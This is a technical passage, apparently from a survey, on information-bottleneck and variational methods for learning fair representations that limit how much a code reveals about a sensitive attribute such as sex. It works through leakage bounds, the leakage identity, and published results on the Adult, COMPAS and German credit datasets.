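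The proof fails at the third step, which assumes that Y and S are independent, so that H(Y|S) = H(Y). Here H(Y) is 1 bit but H(Y|S) is 0.811 bits, because knowing a borrower's sex reduces the uncertainty about repayment. The second step does not require independence, and it gives I(Z;S) ≤ 1 − 0.811 = 0.189 bits. This bound exactly equals the leakage.

The record includes the sex column, so it contains 1 bit of information about S. Compression still removes 0.811 bits of this, leaving 0.189 in the code. The removed part is the information about sex that is unrelated to repayment. Once a borrower's repayment is known, the code reveals nothing more about their sex.

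No sufficient code can do better than this, provided that Y depends on S only through X. The reason is that

I(Y;S|Z) ≤ I(Y;X|Z) + I(Y;S|X,Z).

The first term on the right is zero because Z is sufficient. The second is zero because sex says nothing more about repayment once the record is known, and the code only adds noise to the record. Y and S are therefore related only through Z, and the data processing inequality gives

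I(Z;S) ≥ I(Y;S).

The condition holds automatically if sex is a column of the record. In Adult, where I(Y;S) is roughly 0.04 bits, every sufficient code computed from the full records must leak at least that much. The condition can fail if the bank deletes the column. For example, if the remaining columns are pure noise, the record contains no information about the label, so a constant code is sufficient and leaks nothing about sex, even if sex predicts repayment. In general, the lower bound on leakage falls by I(Y;S|X), the information about the label that sex adds to the record.

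An upper bound follows in a similar way. The code's information about sex is at most I(Y;S) + I(Z;S|Y), and the last term is at most I(Z;X|Y). For a sufficient code, therefore,

I(Y;S) ≤ I(Z;S) ≤ I(Y;S) + I(Z;X) − I(X;Y).

When S is independent of Y, the right-hand inequality reduces to Proposition 3.1. When S depends on Y, compression can remove the surplus but not I(Y;S). For Z = Y, the surplus is zero and both bounds equal 0.189 bits.

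With noisy labels, even the smallest sufficient code may leak much more than the lower bound, I(Y;S). If the record in the example left out repayment, X would contain only sex and the random bits. Sex would then be the only useful predictor, and the minimal sufficient code would be a copy of it. This code would leak the full 1 bit, although I(Y;S) would still be 0.189. Real lending records fall between the two versions, since they contain other predictors of repayment but never repayment itself.

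The same difficulty arises in work on disentanglement, which tries to give each property of the data its own part of the code. In *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, Almudévar and Ortega (2024) point out that a code for shape that indicates a banana also indicates that the colour is probably yellow, however well the encoder separates shape from colour. They therefore require only that the code for one property add no information about the others once that property is known. The code Z = Y, where Y is repayment, meets this standard. But a lender does not know repayment when it decides on a loan, so the standard does not prevent the parity gap.

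Achille and Soatto considered and rejected a definition of nuisance that might seem to extend the proposition to sex. Under that definition, sex is a nuisance whenever it adds no information about the label beyond what the record contains, that is, whenever I(Y;S|X) = 0. They found this too weak because, if the record determines the label, every variable counts as a nuisance, including the label itself.

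As a visual illustration, they also trained a classifier to predict 40 attributes of faces in photographs of celebrities, and a second network to draw a new face from the classifier's code. Here the compression applied to the information in the classifier's weights, and only indirectly to the code. As β increased, the new faces had different backgrounds and hair styles from the originals but kept the hair colour, expression and sex. The classifier had to predict these last three, so removing them from the code would have made its predictions worse.

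### Raising β further

If the minimal sufficient code leaks too much, we could compress it further. In the example, no setting of β in the exact bottleneck is useful for this. Because the record determines the label, Z = Y is optimal at every β between 0 and 1, and at β = 1 smaller codes merely tie with it.

Kolchinsky and colleagues describe a family of these smaller codes, each of which contains the label with probability α and is otherwise blank. A network may reach such codes in practice because its training is only approximate. The table gives results for the example, assuming a firm treats all borrowers with blank codes alike.

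| Probability of reporting the label | Label information (bits) | Leakage (bits) | Parity gap | Accuracy in guessing repayment | Accuracy in guessing sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.189 | 0.50 | 100% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.094 | 0.25 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.019 | 0.05 | 55% | 52.5% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

Under compression, leakage and label information fall in proportion and reach zero together, so removing all leakage means losing the full bit of label information. Extending the argument for the lower bound to codes that are not sufficient gives I(Z;S) ≥ I(Y;S) − [I(X;Y) − I(Z;Y)], which shows that any method that removes all leakage must lose at least 0.189 bits of label information. Penalties that target S can preserve more label information than compression does because they distinguish information about S from information about the label.

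The bottleneck loss does not favour the less revealing of two equally compressed codes. A code that records whether each borrower repaid, with errors for a random tenth of them, holds 0.531 bits about the label and leaks 0.119 bits about sex. A code that records repayment correctly with probability 0.531 and is otherwise blank holds the same amount about the label but leaks only 0.100 bits about sex. Both codes also have the same I(Z;X), so their loss is the same at every β.

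If compression is strong enough, the code keeps no information about the input. Wu, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck*, trained VIBs to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones after flipping 20 percent of the labels at random. Accuracy was no better than guessing above β ≈ 0.31, which is close to the theoretical threshold of (1 − 2 × 0.2)² = 0.36. With very noisy labels, learning could stop at a β of only about 0.002.

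Wu and colleagues also studied which information keeps a code from collapsing. Training can still produce an informative code if the data contain some group of inputs Ω for which

β < (E[p(y|Ω)/p(y)] − 1) / (1/p(Ω) − 1),

where the average is over the labels in the group. The right side is large when the group is common and has a predictable label that is unusual outside it. A group defined by sex can meet this description. In the version of the example where sex is the only useful predictor, men are half the borrowers and 75 percent of them repay, so the right side is 0.25. For any β below 0.25, the best code still carries information about repayment, and all of that information comes from sex. Leakage ends only when the code is empty.

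Compression can also favour a sensitive attribute over a harmless predictor. *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) reports an experiment in which the label matched a property of a handwritten digit (whether it was below five) 75 percent of the time. The image's colour matched the label 80 percent of the time in one half of the training data and 90 percent in the other. Colour therefore gives about 0.39 bits about the label over the whole training set, while the digit's property gives only 0.19. Each takes 1 bit to store, so a code with room for only one retains more information about the label by keeping colour. Networks relied almost entirely on colour, both in ordinary training and with an added bottleneck penalty. If colour stood for sex, the penalty would not have reduced the networks' dependence on it.

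The network also affects which information a real VIB drops first. Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, compared a VIB with an exact solution of the bottleneck problem on a similar set of coloured digits. As compression increased, the two representations changed in different ways. Federici and colleagues explain that the network's architecture influences whether a VIB discards colour, the digit or the style of handwriting. The bank therefore cannot predict from β alone what its codes will lose.

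The tests by Atashin and colleagues on photographs of celebrities are the closest to a fairness application. In one, the label was gender and the attacker tried to infer whether the person wore heavy make-up. In another, the label was whether the person was smiling and the attacker tried to infer whether their mouth was slightly open. Although these attributes are correlated with the labels, leakage still fell as β increased, and it fell further with a 64-dimensional code than with a 128-dimensional one. The lower bound implies that leakage can fall below I(Y;S) only if the code also loses information about the label.

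*Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (2019) studied a related method that also penalises leakage directly. Increasing β made attackers less accurate in every model tested, but it could also stop a model from learning its main task.

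## Removing the attribute with a decoder that is told it

The VIB loss does not include S, but a bank that knows the sex of its past borrowers can use that information in training. For example, it can add a decoder that reconstructs the record from both the code and the borrower's sex. The reconstruction can then succeed even if the code leaves sex out, and the penalty on the rate favors codes that leave it out.

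### The leakage identity

In 2018, Moyer, Gao and colleagues, in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, expressed this idea in terms of mutual information. The chain rule splits the information that Z holds about the pair (X, S) in two ways:

I(Z;X,S) = I(Z;X) + I(Z;S|X)

I(Z;X,S) = I(Z;S) + I(Z;X|S).

If the encoder sees only X, then S adds nothing about Z once X is known, so I(Z;S|X) = 0. Equating the two lines gives

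I(Z;S) = I(Z;X) − I(Z;X|S).

The leakage is the information the code holds about the record, minus the information it holds about differences between people of the same sex. In the earlier example, where repayment matches sex for 75 percent of borrowers, the code Z = Y holds 1 bit about the record and 0.811 bits within each sex, so the leakage is 0.189 bits, as before.

The condition on the encoder is needed. Suppose the record is pure noise, but the encoder also receives sex separately and copies it into the code. Both terms on the right are then zero, even though the code contains 1 bit of information about sex.

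Since I(Z;X|S) = H(X|S) − H(X|Z,S), the identity can also take this form:

I(Z;S) = I(Z;X) + H(X|Z,S) − H(X|S).

The last term depends only on the data, so the bank can reduce leakage by reducing the sum of the first two. These are the information in the code and the uncertainty about the record that remains when a decoder has both the code and the borrower's sex.

Suppose a record consists of two independent, fair binary digits, one for sex and one for whether the borrower has a degree. The loss is the decoder's remaining uncertainty plus β times the information in the code. With an ordinary decoder, the loss is 2β if the encoder copies both digits and 1 + β if it copies only the degree, so the encoder stores sex whenever β is below 1. With a decoder that is given the sex digit, copying both digits still gives a loss of 2β, but copying only the degree gives a loss of β, because storing sex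 no longer reduces the decoder's uncertainty.

For any record, the loss with the informed decoder is

H(X|Z,S) + β I(Z;X) = H(X|S) + β I(Z;S) − (1 − β) I(Z;X|S).

The objective penalises leakage with weight β and rewards detail within each group with weight 1 − β. At β = 1 only the leakage penalty remains, so every optimal code is independent of S. Gitiaux and Rangwala (2022) prove the corresponding result for the whole trade-off between rate and reconstruction error in *SoFaiR*. But an empty code is also optimal at β = 1, and for β > 1 it is the only optimal code.

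### Does the decoder's copy suffice?

Real networks remove much less of the attribute than this theory predicts. Wang, Koike-Akino and Erdogmus (2018), in *Invariant Representations from Adversarially Censored Autoencoders*, trained variational autoencoders on MNIST with the digit as the attribute to remove, so that the code would keep only handwriting style. They gave the rate its standard weight of 1, at which the ideal code leaks nothing. An attacker identified the digit from an ordinary autoencoder's codes 97.1 percent of the time. Telling the decoder the digit lowered this to 84.1 percent, and telling the encoder as well lowered it to 75.1 percent, compared with about 10 percent for random guessing. Wang and colleagues suggest that imperfect optimisation and the limited form of the networks may explain the gap. Putting more weight on the rate lowered the attacker's accuracy close to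 chance but made the reconstructed digits blurrier.

However, the informed decoder does make a difference. Gitiaux and Rangwala trained otherwise similar models with and without S as an input to the decoder, and plotted estimated leakage against reconstruction error. They summarised each curve by the area under it, scaled to allow comparison across datasets. On Adult, with sex as the attribute, the area was 0.32 with the informed decoder and 0.58 without it. On Heritage Health, with combinations of sex and age, the areas were 0.62 and 0.73.

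### The Variational Fair Autoencoder

*The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (Louizos, Swersky and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known design of this kind, which predates the identity's use in this field. Both the encoder and the decoder receive S. The loss combines the reconstruction error with the KL divergence from the encoder's output to a standard normal prior shared by all groups. Because the encoder receives S, this divergence limits I(Z;X,S), and the identity holds only if the pair (X, S) counts as the input. The practical drawback is that the bank would need to know every new applicant's sex to encode their record.

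Louizos and colleagues warn that when S and Y are correlated, training only on reconstruction can make the code useless for predicting Y. Suppose a record contains only a borrower's sex and whether they repaid, and 75 percent of borrowers are either men who repaid or women who defaulted. A code that reports only whether a borrower is in this group is independent of sex, and a decoder that knows sex can rebuild the whole record from it. But a lending firm that does not know sex learns nothing about repayment from the code, because half of the group repaid and half defaulted.

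Another code has three values:

- "repaid", for every woman who repaid and a random third of the men who did;
- "defaulted", for every man who defaulted and a random third of the women who did;
- "unclear", for everyone else.

In each group, 25 percent of borrowers get the first value, 25 percent the second and 50 percent the third, so this code leaks nothing either. A decoder that knows sex can again rebuild the record, because an "unclear" man always repaid and an "unclear" woman always defaulted. Both codes hold 0.811 bits about the record, so their reconstruction loss is the same. But the three-valued code holds half a bit about repayment, whereas compression alone could stop the leakage only by removing the entire bit.

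The encoder must therefore be trained to produce codes that predict the label. Louizos and colleagues do this in two ways. Their model treats the code as generated from the label and a second hidden variable, which accounts for the remaining variation. They also train a classifier to predict the label from the code. Rewarding codes that predict the label can bring sex back into them if sex is correlated with the label, so they add a further penalty, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

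The MMD measures how far apart two sets of codes are:

MMD = average k(z,z′) among men + average k(z,z′) among women − 2 × average k(z,z′) between men and women,

where k(z,z′) = exp(−γ‖z − z′‖²) is a similarity that falls from 1 towards 0 as two codes move apart. With unlimited data, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. It therefore detects differences that a comparison of averages misses. For the earlier prototype, with probabilities of 0.5 for every man and 0.1 or 0.9 for women, the MMD with γ = 1 is 1 + 0.764 − 2 × 0.852 = 0.059. To avoid comparing every pair of codes in a batch, Louizos and colleagues approximate the MMD with 500 random features.

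On Adult, Zemel and colleagues' prototype method had the best label accuracy and the smallest gap in predictions between groups, but a random forest, which combines many decision trees, recovered the sensitive attribute from the method's codes. The Variational Fair Autoencoder hid the attribute better. On Heritage Health, every classifier apparently predicted that no patient would go to hospital, so we can learn little from the accuracy figures about what the codes preserve.

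The method worked best when the unwanted attribute was a true nuisance. In one test, the task was to recognise 38 people in photographs lit from five directions while hiding the lighting direction. A linear attacker's accuracy on lighting fell from 96.1 percent with the raw images to 56.5 percent with the codes, and accuracy in recognising the person rose from 78 to 84.6 percent. Louizos and colleagues made predictions from randomly drawn codes because they found the noise helped hide the attribute. Kim and colleagues later found that noise also helped in the ordinary VIB.

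Botros and Tomczak (2018), in *Hierarchical VampPrior Variational Fair Auto-Encoder*, measured the effect of adding the MMD penalty on the Adult dataset. It reduced the difference between the sexes in average predicted probability from 5.4 to 2.5 percentage points, while label accuracy fell from 82.0 to 81.3 percent. A logistic regression predicted sex from the code with 67.4 percent accuracy, against 67.0 percent for always guessing "man". This suggests almost complete removal, but only as measured by a linear classifier.

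Botros and Tomczak also tried penalizing I(Z;S|X) instead of the MMD. When only 5 percent of the records included sex, this reduced the difference in predictions to 5.6 points, compared with 8.1 with the MMD. I(Z;S|X) is already zero when the encoder sees only X, so the penalty only stops the encoder from using its separate copy of sex. The code can still reveal sex through marital status or occupation.

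### A leakage penalty for the VIB

Moyer and colleagues put the penalty on I(Z;S) itself. They start from the bottleneck loss and add a leakage term with weight λ:

H(Y|Z) + β I(Z;X) + λ I(Z;S).

Substituting the identity and dropping the constant H(X|S) gives

H(Y|Z) + (β + λ) I(Z;X) + λ H(X|Z,S).

As in the VIB, cross-entropies replace the two conditional entropies, and the average KL divergence replaces I(Z;X). The loss for training is the average of

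−log q(y|z) + (β + λ) KL(p(z|x) ‖ p(z)) − λ log q(x|z,s).

This requires three networks. The encoder p(z|x) takes only the record as input, the predictor q(y|z) takes only the code, and the conditional decoder q(x|z,s) takes the code and sex. The bank can discard the conditional decoder after training, so it doesn't need to know a new applicant's sex. Moyer and colleagues consider this an important advantage where collecting the attribute is expensive or legally inadvisable.

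The KL term contains p(z), the distribution of codes over all records. Instead of a fixed prior, Moyer and colleagues use the codes in the current training batch. With B records, p(z) is approximately the average of their B encoder distributions. The KL divergence from a normal distribution to such a mixture has no exact formula, but the divergence between two normal distributions does. In one dimension it is

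ln(σ′/σ) + [σ² + (μ − μ′)²]/(2σ′²) − ½.

KL divergence is convex, so the divergence to the mixture is at most the average of the divergences to its members:

KL(p(z|x) ‖ p(z)) ≤ (1/B) Σ KL(p(z|x) ‖ p(z|x′)),

where the sum runs over the records x′ in the batch. A batch of 128 records has 16,384 pairs, but matrix algebra makes the computation fast. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, saw the reliance on normal distributions as its biggest drawback.

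This bound avoids an arbitrary prior but can be very loose. For the earlier code with two clusters, the divergence between clusters is 32 nats, and the average over pairs is 16 nats, or 23 bits. The bound with the standard normal prior is 3.34 bits, and the code carries at most 1 bit of information. The pairwise penalty therefore discourages well-separated codes much more strongly than their information content justifies.

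The conference paper gives the bound incorrectly, with a sum in place of the average and an added multiple of the entropy of the encoder's noise. If all the codes and their noise shrink together, this expression falls even though no information is lost. Moyer and colleagues later corrected an error in their Gaussian approximation, and the correction changed their main result.

### Results on Adult and German credit

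Moyer and colleagues compared their method with the Variational Fair Autoencoder and with an adversarial method by Xie and colleagues. For each method, they trained new attackers on the finished codes, ranging from a logistic regression to a network with three hidden layers. The sensitive attribute was sex on Adult and age on German credit. The table gives the attacker's accuracy, where lower is better, and the accuracy on the label.

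| Dataset | Method | Attacker | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Always giving the commoner answer | 67.5% | 75.2% |
| Adult | Variational Fair Autoencoder | 88.2% | 84.2% |
| Adult | Adversarial method | 88.8% | 83.1% |
| Adult | VIB with leakage penalty, corrected | 77.6% | 84.2% |
| Adult | VIB with leakage penalty, as first published | 67.5% | 84.4% |
| German credit | Always giving the commoner answer | 72.5% | 69.5% |
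| German credit | Variational Fair Autoencoder | 71.7% | 72.0% |
| German credit | Adversarial method | 81.1% | 69.5% |
| German credit | VIB with leakage penalty | 69.8% | 71.0% |

In the first published result for Adult, the attacker did no better than always guessing "man", which suggested complete removal. The attacker's corrected accuracy is 10 points above that baseline. This is still about half the margin for the Variational Fair Autoencoder, at the same label accuracy, so the leakage penalty is an improvement.

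The corrected figure also gives a minimum for the leakage. By Fano's inequality, if someone can guess sex, a binary attribute, from the code with 77.6 percent accuracy, at most 0.767 bits of uncertainty about it remain. The uncertainty before seeing the code is 0.910 bits, so the code leaks at least 0.14 bits. That is more than three times the roughly 0.04 bits that income reveals about sex. Some of the excess may be unavoidable at this level of accuracy in predicting income, because the columns that predict income can reveal more about sex than income does.

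On the German credit dataset, no method predicts the label more than 2.5 points better than the baseline, and Moyer and colleagues conclude that the dataset is too small to distinguish the methods.

The Adult results also show how much the measured leakage depends on the attacker. Botros and Tomczak had used logistic regression and found almost no information about sex in the codes of the Variational Fair Autoencoder, but here a stronger attacker predicted sex from such codes with 88.2 percent accuracy. Moyer and colleagues had to use logistic regression to reproduce the low leakage that Louizos and colleagues had reported.

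### Upper bounds and adversaries

Xie and colleagues' method represents a common alternative to the informed decoder. In adversarial training, a second network, the adversary, learns to predict S from Z while the encoder learns to make it fail. For any adversary q(s|z),

I(Z;S) ≥ H(S) + average of log q(s|z).

The two sides are equal only if the adversary is the best possible predictor of S. The adversary is trained to raise the right side, and the encoder is trained to lower it. But the right side is a lower bound on leakage, so lowering it does not necessarily lower the leakage. Suppose every man has the code 0, while half the women have +1 and the other half −1. A logistic regression trained on these codes gives everyone a 50 percent chance of being a woman, so the bound is zero. The true leakage is 1 bit, and a network with one hidden layer could recover sex perfectly.

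Moyer and colleagues found that the adversary trained alongside Xie and colleagues' encoder could not predict the attribute well, but a new attacker trained afterwards on the same codes could predict it easily. They could not reproduce the low leakage Xie and colleagues had reported, and they acknowledge that they may have accidentally built a stronger attacker.

The reconstruction approach minimises an upper bound:

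I(Z;S) ≤ average KL(p(z|x) ‖ p(z)) + average of −log q(x|z,s) − H(X|S).

A weak decoder makes this bound too high, but the bound remains valid. However, H(X|S) is unknown for real records. The bank can still train on the other two terms, because H(X|S) is constant and does not affect the gradient, but it cannot calculate the bound and so cannot promise its customers a particular limit on leakage. It would still need to test the codes with attackers, which provide only lower bounds on leakage.

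A better bound does not guarantee better codes. Moyer and colleagues accept that adversarial training can do equally well if the adversary is optimal, and suggest training adversaries for longer. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, adding an adversary to the informed decoder hid the digit with less damage to the reconstructions than putting more weight on the rate. However, they measured leakage with an adversary trained alongside the encoder, which weakens this evidence. On Adult, Gitiaux and Rangwala found that two adversarial methods still leaked information about sex however strongly they weighted the adversary. When the attribute combined sex and race, though, one of those methods gave the best accuracy at low leakage.

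### Counting bits instead of adding noise

Gitiaux and Rangwala (2021), in *Fair Representations by Compression*, use the informed decoder without any separate penalty on leakage. They also do without labels in training, since an organisation that sells data often cannot know what buyers will predict. Their loss is

average of −log q(x|z,s) + β H(Z),

where Z is a string of binary digits. The encoder has no noise, so the record determines the code and I(Z;X) equals the entropy H(Z). A string of m binary digits can hold at most m bits, so the rate stays finite without noise.

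The encoder outputs real numbers, which a further layer maps to the range from 0 to 1 and rounds to 0 or 1. Rounding has no useful derivative, so backpropagation uses a smooth approximation, while the decoder still receives the rounded digits. Another network estimates H(Z) by predicting each digit from the digits before it. Its cross-entropy is never below the true entropy, so the estimate is again an upper bound. Better predictions lower the estimated rate, which both networks are trained to minimize, whereas an encoder and an adversary have opposing objectives.

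Gitiaux and Rangwala tested the method on Adult, COMPAS, Heritage Health and artificial images of shapes. The sensitive attributes combined characteristics, such as sex and race on Adult, which gave ten groups. They trained 50 models for each value of β, then trained attackers and label classifiers on records that the encoder had not seen. On every dataset, reducing the rate made the attackers less accurate with both binary and noisy codes. At a given attacker accuracy, binary codes gave better label predictions than noisy codes on COMPAS and the images, and similarly good ones on Adult and Heritage Health.

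Attacker accuracy varied considerably between models with the same rate, especially on Adult and COMPAS. Gitiaux and Rangwala attribute this to small test sets, with 617 people for COMPAS and 3,256 for Adult. A bank that picks β from such a curve could therefore get a model that leaks more than the curve shows.

On the Adult dataset, compression appeared to remove sex faster than income. Raising β from 0 to 0.35 reduced the separation between women's and men's codes by 30 percent, but reduced the separation between income groups by only 8 percent. This fits the theory that telling the decoder S directs compression towards removing S, although distances between codes measure information only indirectly.

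### The cost of reconstruction

The identity requires a decoder that reconstructs the whole record, even when the bank wants to predict only repayment. Gitiaux and Rangwala do this deliberately. Their loss rewards every detail that distinguishes people of the same sex, because any detail might be useful to some future buyer, but the bank doesn't need most of them.

In principle, Moyer and colleagues' loss avoids the waste. Storing one random bit that has nothing to do with repayment or sex adds β + λ to the rate term and lowers the reconstruction term by λ. The loss therefore rises by β, as in the ordinary VIB, so the best code leaves the bit out.

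Actual decoders usually predict each column separately, which changes this calculation. Suppose two columns of the record contain the same random bit. If the code omits it, the decoder's error is 1 bit for each column, or 2 bits in total, although the true uncertainty is only 1 bit. Storing the bit now adds β + λ to the loss and removes 2λ, so the encoder keeps the whole bit whenever λ is larger than β. Real records contain many overlapping columns, such as marital status and relationship status in the Adult dataset. The stronger the penalty on leakage, the more the loss falls when the encoder stores the information these columns share, whether or not that information helps to predict the label.

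These details take up room in a code of limited size (30 dimensions in Moyer and colleagues' experiments). They can also carry traces of sex that a strong attacker can combine. A decoder that used Z and S to predict only the label would not need them.

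## Keeping only the label information that the attribute does not carry

A decoder that uses Z and S to predict only the label also removes a conflict from the training objective. Moyer and colleagues' loss rewards everything the code holds about repayment, including the part that sex also carries, and then penalises information about sex. Expanding I(Y;Z,S) in two orders with the chain rule separates the parts:

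I(Y;Z) = I(Y;Z|S) + [I(Y;S) − I(Y;S|Z)].

The first term on the right is the information the code carries about repayment among people of the same sex. The bracket is the information sex carries about repayment, minus what sex still adds once the code is known. The bracket is largest when the code already holds everything sex could add about repayment, so rewarding I(Y;Z) partly rewards putting sex into the code.

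In the running example, repayment matches sex for 75 percent of borrowers. The code Z = Y contains 1 bit of information about repayment, with 0.811 bits counted in the first term and 0.189 in the bracket. The three-valued code from the previous section contains no information about sex, but only half a bit about repayment. Under Moyer and colleagues' objective, Z = Y has a lower loss than the three-valued code until β + λ exceeds about 2.65.

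Gupta and colleagues propose rewarding only I(Y;Z|S). Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2020) independently arrived at the same term in *A Variational Approach to Privacy and Fairness*.

### The conditional fairness bottleneck

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues call their version the conditional fairness bottleneck. The code must keep at least r bits of I(Y;Z|S). Subject to that, it should hold as little as possible about sex, and as little as possible about details of the record that neither sex nor repayment accounts for:

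minimise I(Z;S) + I(Z;X|S,Y), subject to I(Y;Z|S) ≥ r.

Giving the constraint a weight μ turns this into a single loss, I(Z;S) + I(Z;X|S,Y) − μ I(Y;Z|S). Four steps simplify it.

1. The encoder sees only X, so the leakage identity gives I(Z;X) = I(Z;S) + I(Z;X|S).
2. The label also affects the code only through X, so I(Z;X|S) = I(Y;Z|S) + I(Z;X|S,Y).
3. Together these show that the first two terms of the loss equal I(Z;X) − I(Y;Z|S). The loss is therefore I(Z;X) − (1 + μ) I(Y;Z|S).
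4. Dividing by 1 + μ, writing β for 1/(1 + μ) and adding the constant H(Y|S) gives H(Y|Z,S) + β I(Z;X).

The result is the ordinary bottleneck loss with S added to the condition in the first term. The same two bounds as in the VIB make it trainable, and the loss is the average of

−log q(y|z,s) + β KL(p(z|x) ‖ r(z)).

The only change to a VIB implementation is that the label decoder receives the borrower's sex along with the code. Storing sex in the code then adds to the rate without helping the decoder, as with the decoder that rebuilds the record.

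Writing the loss in terms of its parts shows what β controls:

H(Y|S) + β I(Z;S) + β I(Z;X|S,Y) − (1 − β) I(Y;Z|S).

The objective penalizes a bit of information about sex exactly as much as a bit about the clerk who typed the form. The bank therefore cannot penalize leakage more heavily without also compressing everything else, and at β = 1 an empty code is optimal. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues also prove that the constrained problem is not convex, so gradient descent may miss the best code, and some values of r may be unattainable with any weight.

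### Results on Adult and COMPAS

The experiments used small networks, with one hidden layer of 100 units in the encoder and a two-dimensional code. The encoder did not receive the sensitive attribute as input. After training, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues fitted a logistic regression and a random forest to predict the label and the attribute from the codes alone.

They compared their results with Zemel and colleagues' prototypes and two later methods. The Flexibly Fair Variational Autoencoder (FFVAE) puts information about the attribute in a separate part of the code, which the user can discard. CFAIR uses adversarial training. In the table, which follows Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, the first figure in each cell is for logistic regression and the second for the random forest. The error gap is the difference between the groups' error rates. Accuracies are in percent and gaps in percentage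 points.

| Dataset | Method | Label accuracy | Attacker accuracy | Parity gap | Error gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Prototypes | 84 / 84 | 66 / 98 | 7 / 16 | 10 / 12 | 18 / 7 |
| Adult | Conditional bottleneck, β = 0.06 | 82 / 80 | 66 / 62 | 8 / 8 | 12 / 13 | 9 / 9 |
| Adult | FFVAE | 77 / 75 | 67 / 61 | 0 / 1 | 17 / 12 | 4 / 4 |
| Adult | CFAIR | 77 / 71 | 69 / 65 | 2 / 1 | 17 / 12 | 2 / 4 |
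| Adult | Conditional bottleneck, β = 0.51 | 76 / 72 | 67 / 61 | 0 / 0 | 19 / 15 | 0 / 0 |
| COMPAS | Prototypes | 64 / 67 | 51 / 99 | 14 / 21 | 7 / 3 | 11 / 19 |
| COMPAS | Conditional bottleneck, β = 0.03 | 63 / 58 | 59 / 52 | 16 / 10 | 6 / 4 | 13 / 8 |
| COMPAS | FFVAE | 54 / 51 | 50 / 50 | 0 / 1 | 12 / 5 | 0 / 4 |
| COMPAS | CFAIR (its own classifier) | – | – | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| COMPAS | Conditional bottleneck, β = 0.13 | 54 / 52 | 52 / 49 | 0 / 2 | 14 / 4 | 0 / 3 |

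The weaker setting on Adult gives the most useful result. In the data, the share of high earners is about 20 percentage points higher among men than among women. The codes reduce this gap to 8 points in the predictions of either classifier, with 80 to 82 percent accuracy. Prototypes look just as fair when tested with logistic regression, but the random forest recovers sex from them almost perfectly, and its income predictions have a gap of 16 points.

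The zero gaps are much less impressive. On Adult, always predicting a low income is right 75.2 percent of the time, and the conditional bottleneck reaches at most 76 percent when its gap is zero. Always predicting a low income is wrong for about 31 percent of men and 11 percent of women, a gap of 20 points, and the logistic regression has a similar error gap of 19 points. Its predictions must therefore be nearly constant, which also explains the equalized odds gap of zero. On COMPAS, the accuracy is 54 percent, compared with 54.5 percent for always predicting the more common label. The FFVAE has the same problem on both datasets.

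All these figures come from a single random seed. COMPAS has only 1,852 test records, so differences of one or two points there could be due to chance.

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues also trained a version without labels, in which the decoder rebuilds the record from the code and S. On Adult, a random forest recovered sex from these codes with 60 to 64 percent accuracy, compared with 81 to 95 percent from the codes of the Variational Fair Autoencoder. They attribute the difference to the latter's encoder, which receives sex as an input and can copy it into the code.

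### A separate price for leakage

Gupta and colleagues' method, the Fair Contrastive Representation Learner (FCRL), combines the conditional label term with a leakage penalty that has its own weight. In the notation used here, it minimises H(Y|Z,S) + λ I(Z;S). The leakage identity splits the penalty in two, and in practice Gupta and colleagues give the second part an extra factor κ:

H(Y|Z,S) + λ [I(Z;X) − κ I(Z;X|S)].

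The identity requires κ = 1, but they found that κ = 2 worked better and used it for their main results. Substituting the identity back in shows what the factor does, since the penalty equals

λ [I(Z;S) + (1 − κ) I(Z;X|S)].

At κ = 0 this is the conditional fairness bottleneck, which penalises leakage and all other information equally. At κ = 1 it penalises only leakage. At κ = 2 the loss rewards detail that distinguishes people of the same sex, whether or not that detail helps to predict the label. With exact information terms, the penalty at κ = 2 is lower than the leakage whenever the code holds any such detail, so a low penalty during training does not guarantee low leakage.

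Machado de Freitas and Geiger (2022), in *FUNCK*, study the same family of objectives and also use κ of at least 1, with a decoder that rebuilds the record. Their version can learn from unlabelled records by dropping the label term for them. This could suit a lender, which has no repayment labels for the applicants it refused. The method still needs a reasonable amount of data. They could not learn useful codes from the German credit dataset, which has 1,000 customers.

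FCRL avoids rebuilding the record. To estimate I(Z;X|S), a scoring network takes one borrower's record and rates how well it fits each of M codes from borrowers of the same sex, one of which is the borrower's own. With f as the score, the bound is

I(Z;X|S) ≥ average of log { e^f(z,x,s) / [(1/M) Σⱼ e^f(zⱼ,x,s)] }.

Suppose four women are in the batch, and for one woman's record the values of e^f are 8 for her own code and 1, 1 and 2 for the others. The average is 3, so her record contributes log₂(8/3) = 1.4 bits. If the network always identified the right code with certainty, the estimate would reach its maximum of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Everyone in the comparison has the same sex, so storing sex in the code does not help the network find the match, but storing any detail that distinguishes a borrower from the others does. The network does not have to predict every column of the record.

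### Setting a limit in place of a weight

The main competitor in Gupta and colleagues' tests was Mutual Information-based Fair Representations (MIFR), a method from Song, Kalluri and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Controllable Fair Representations*. It conditions on S in the same way but applies this to the whole record, because Song and colleagues assume that the data owner does not know which labels buyers will want to predict. The goal is to

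maximise I(Z;X|S), subject to I(Z;S) < ε.

A conditional decoder provides a lower bound on I(Z;X|S). Leakage can be measured by the rate, which never understates it, or by an adversary's success in predicting S, which tracks leakage more closely but can understate it. A strict limit on the rate also limits I(Z;X|S), leaving little information in the code.

Song and colleagues argue that earlier methods, including the Variational Fair Autoencoder, solve approximately this problem with fixed weights on the penalties. Because there is no simple way to tell how much leakage a given weight will produce, the user has to train many models and pick one that meets the limit. Song and colleagues instead adjust the weights during training. The weight on a leakage measure rises while the measure exceeds its limit, which forces the encoder to discard detail until the measure is within the limit.

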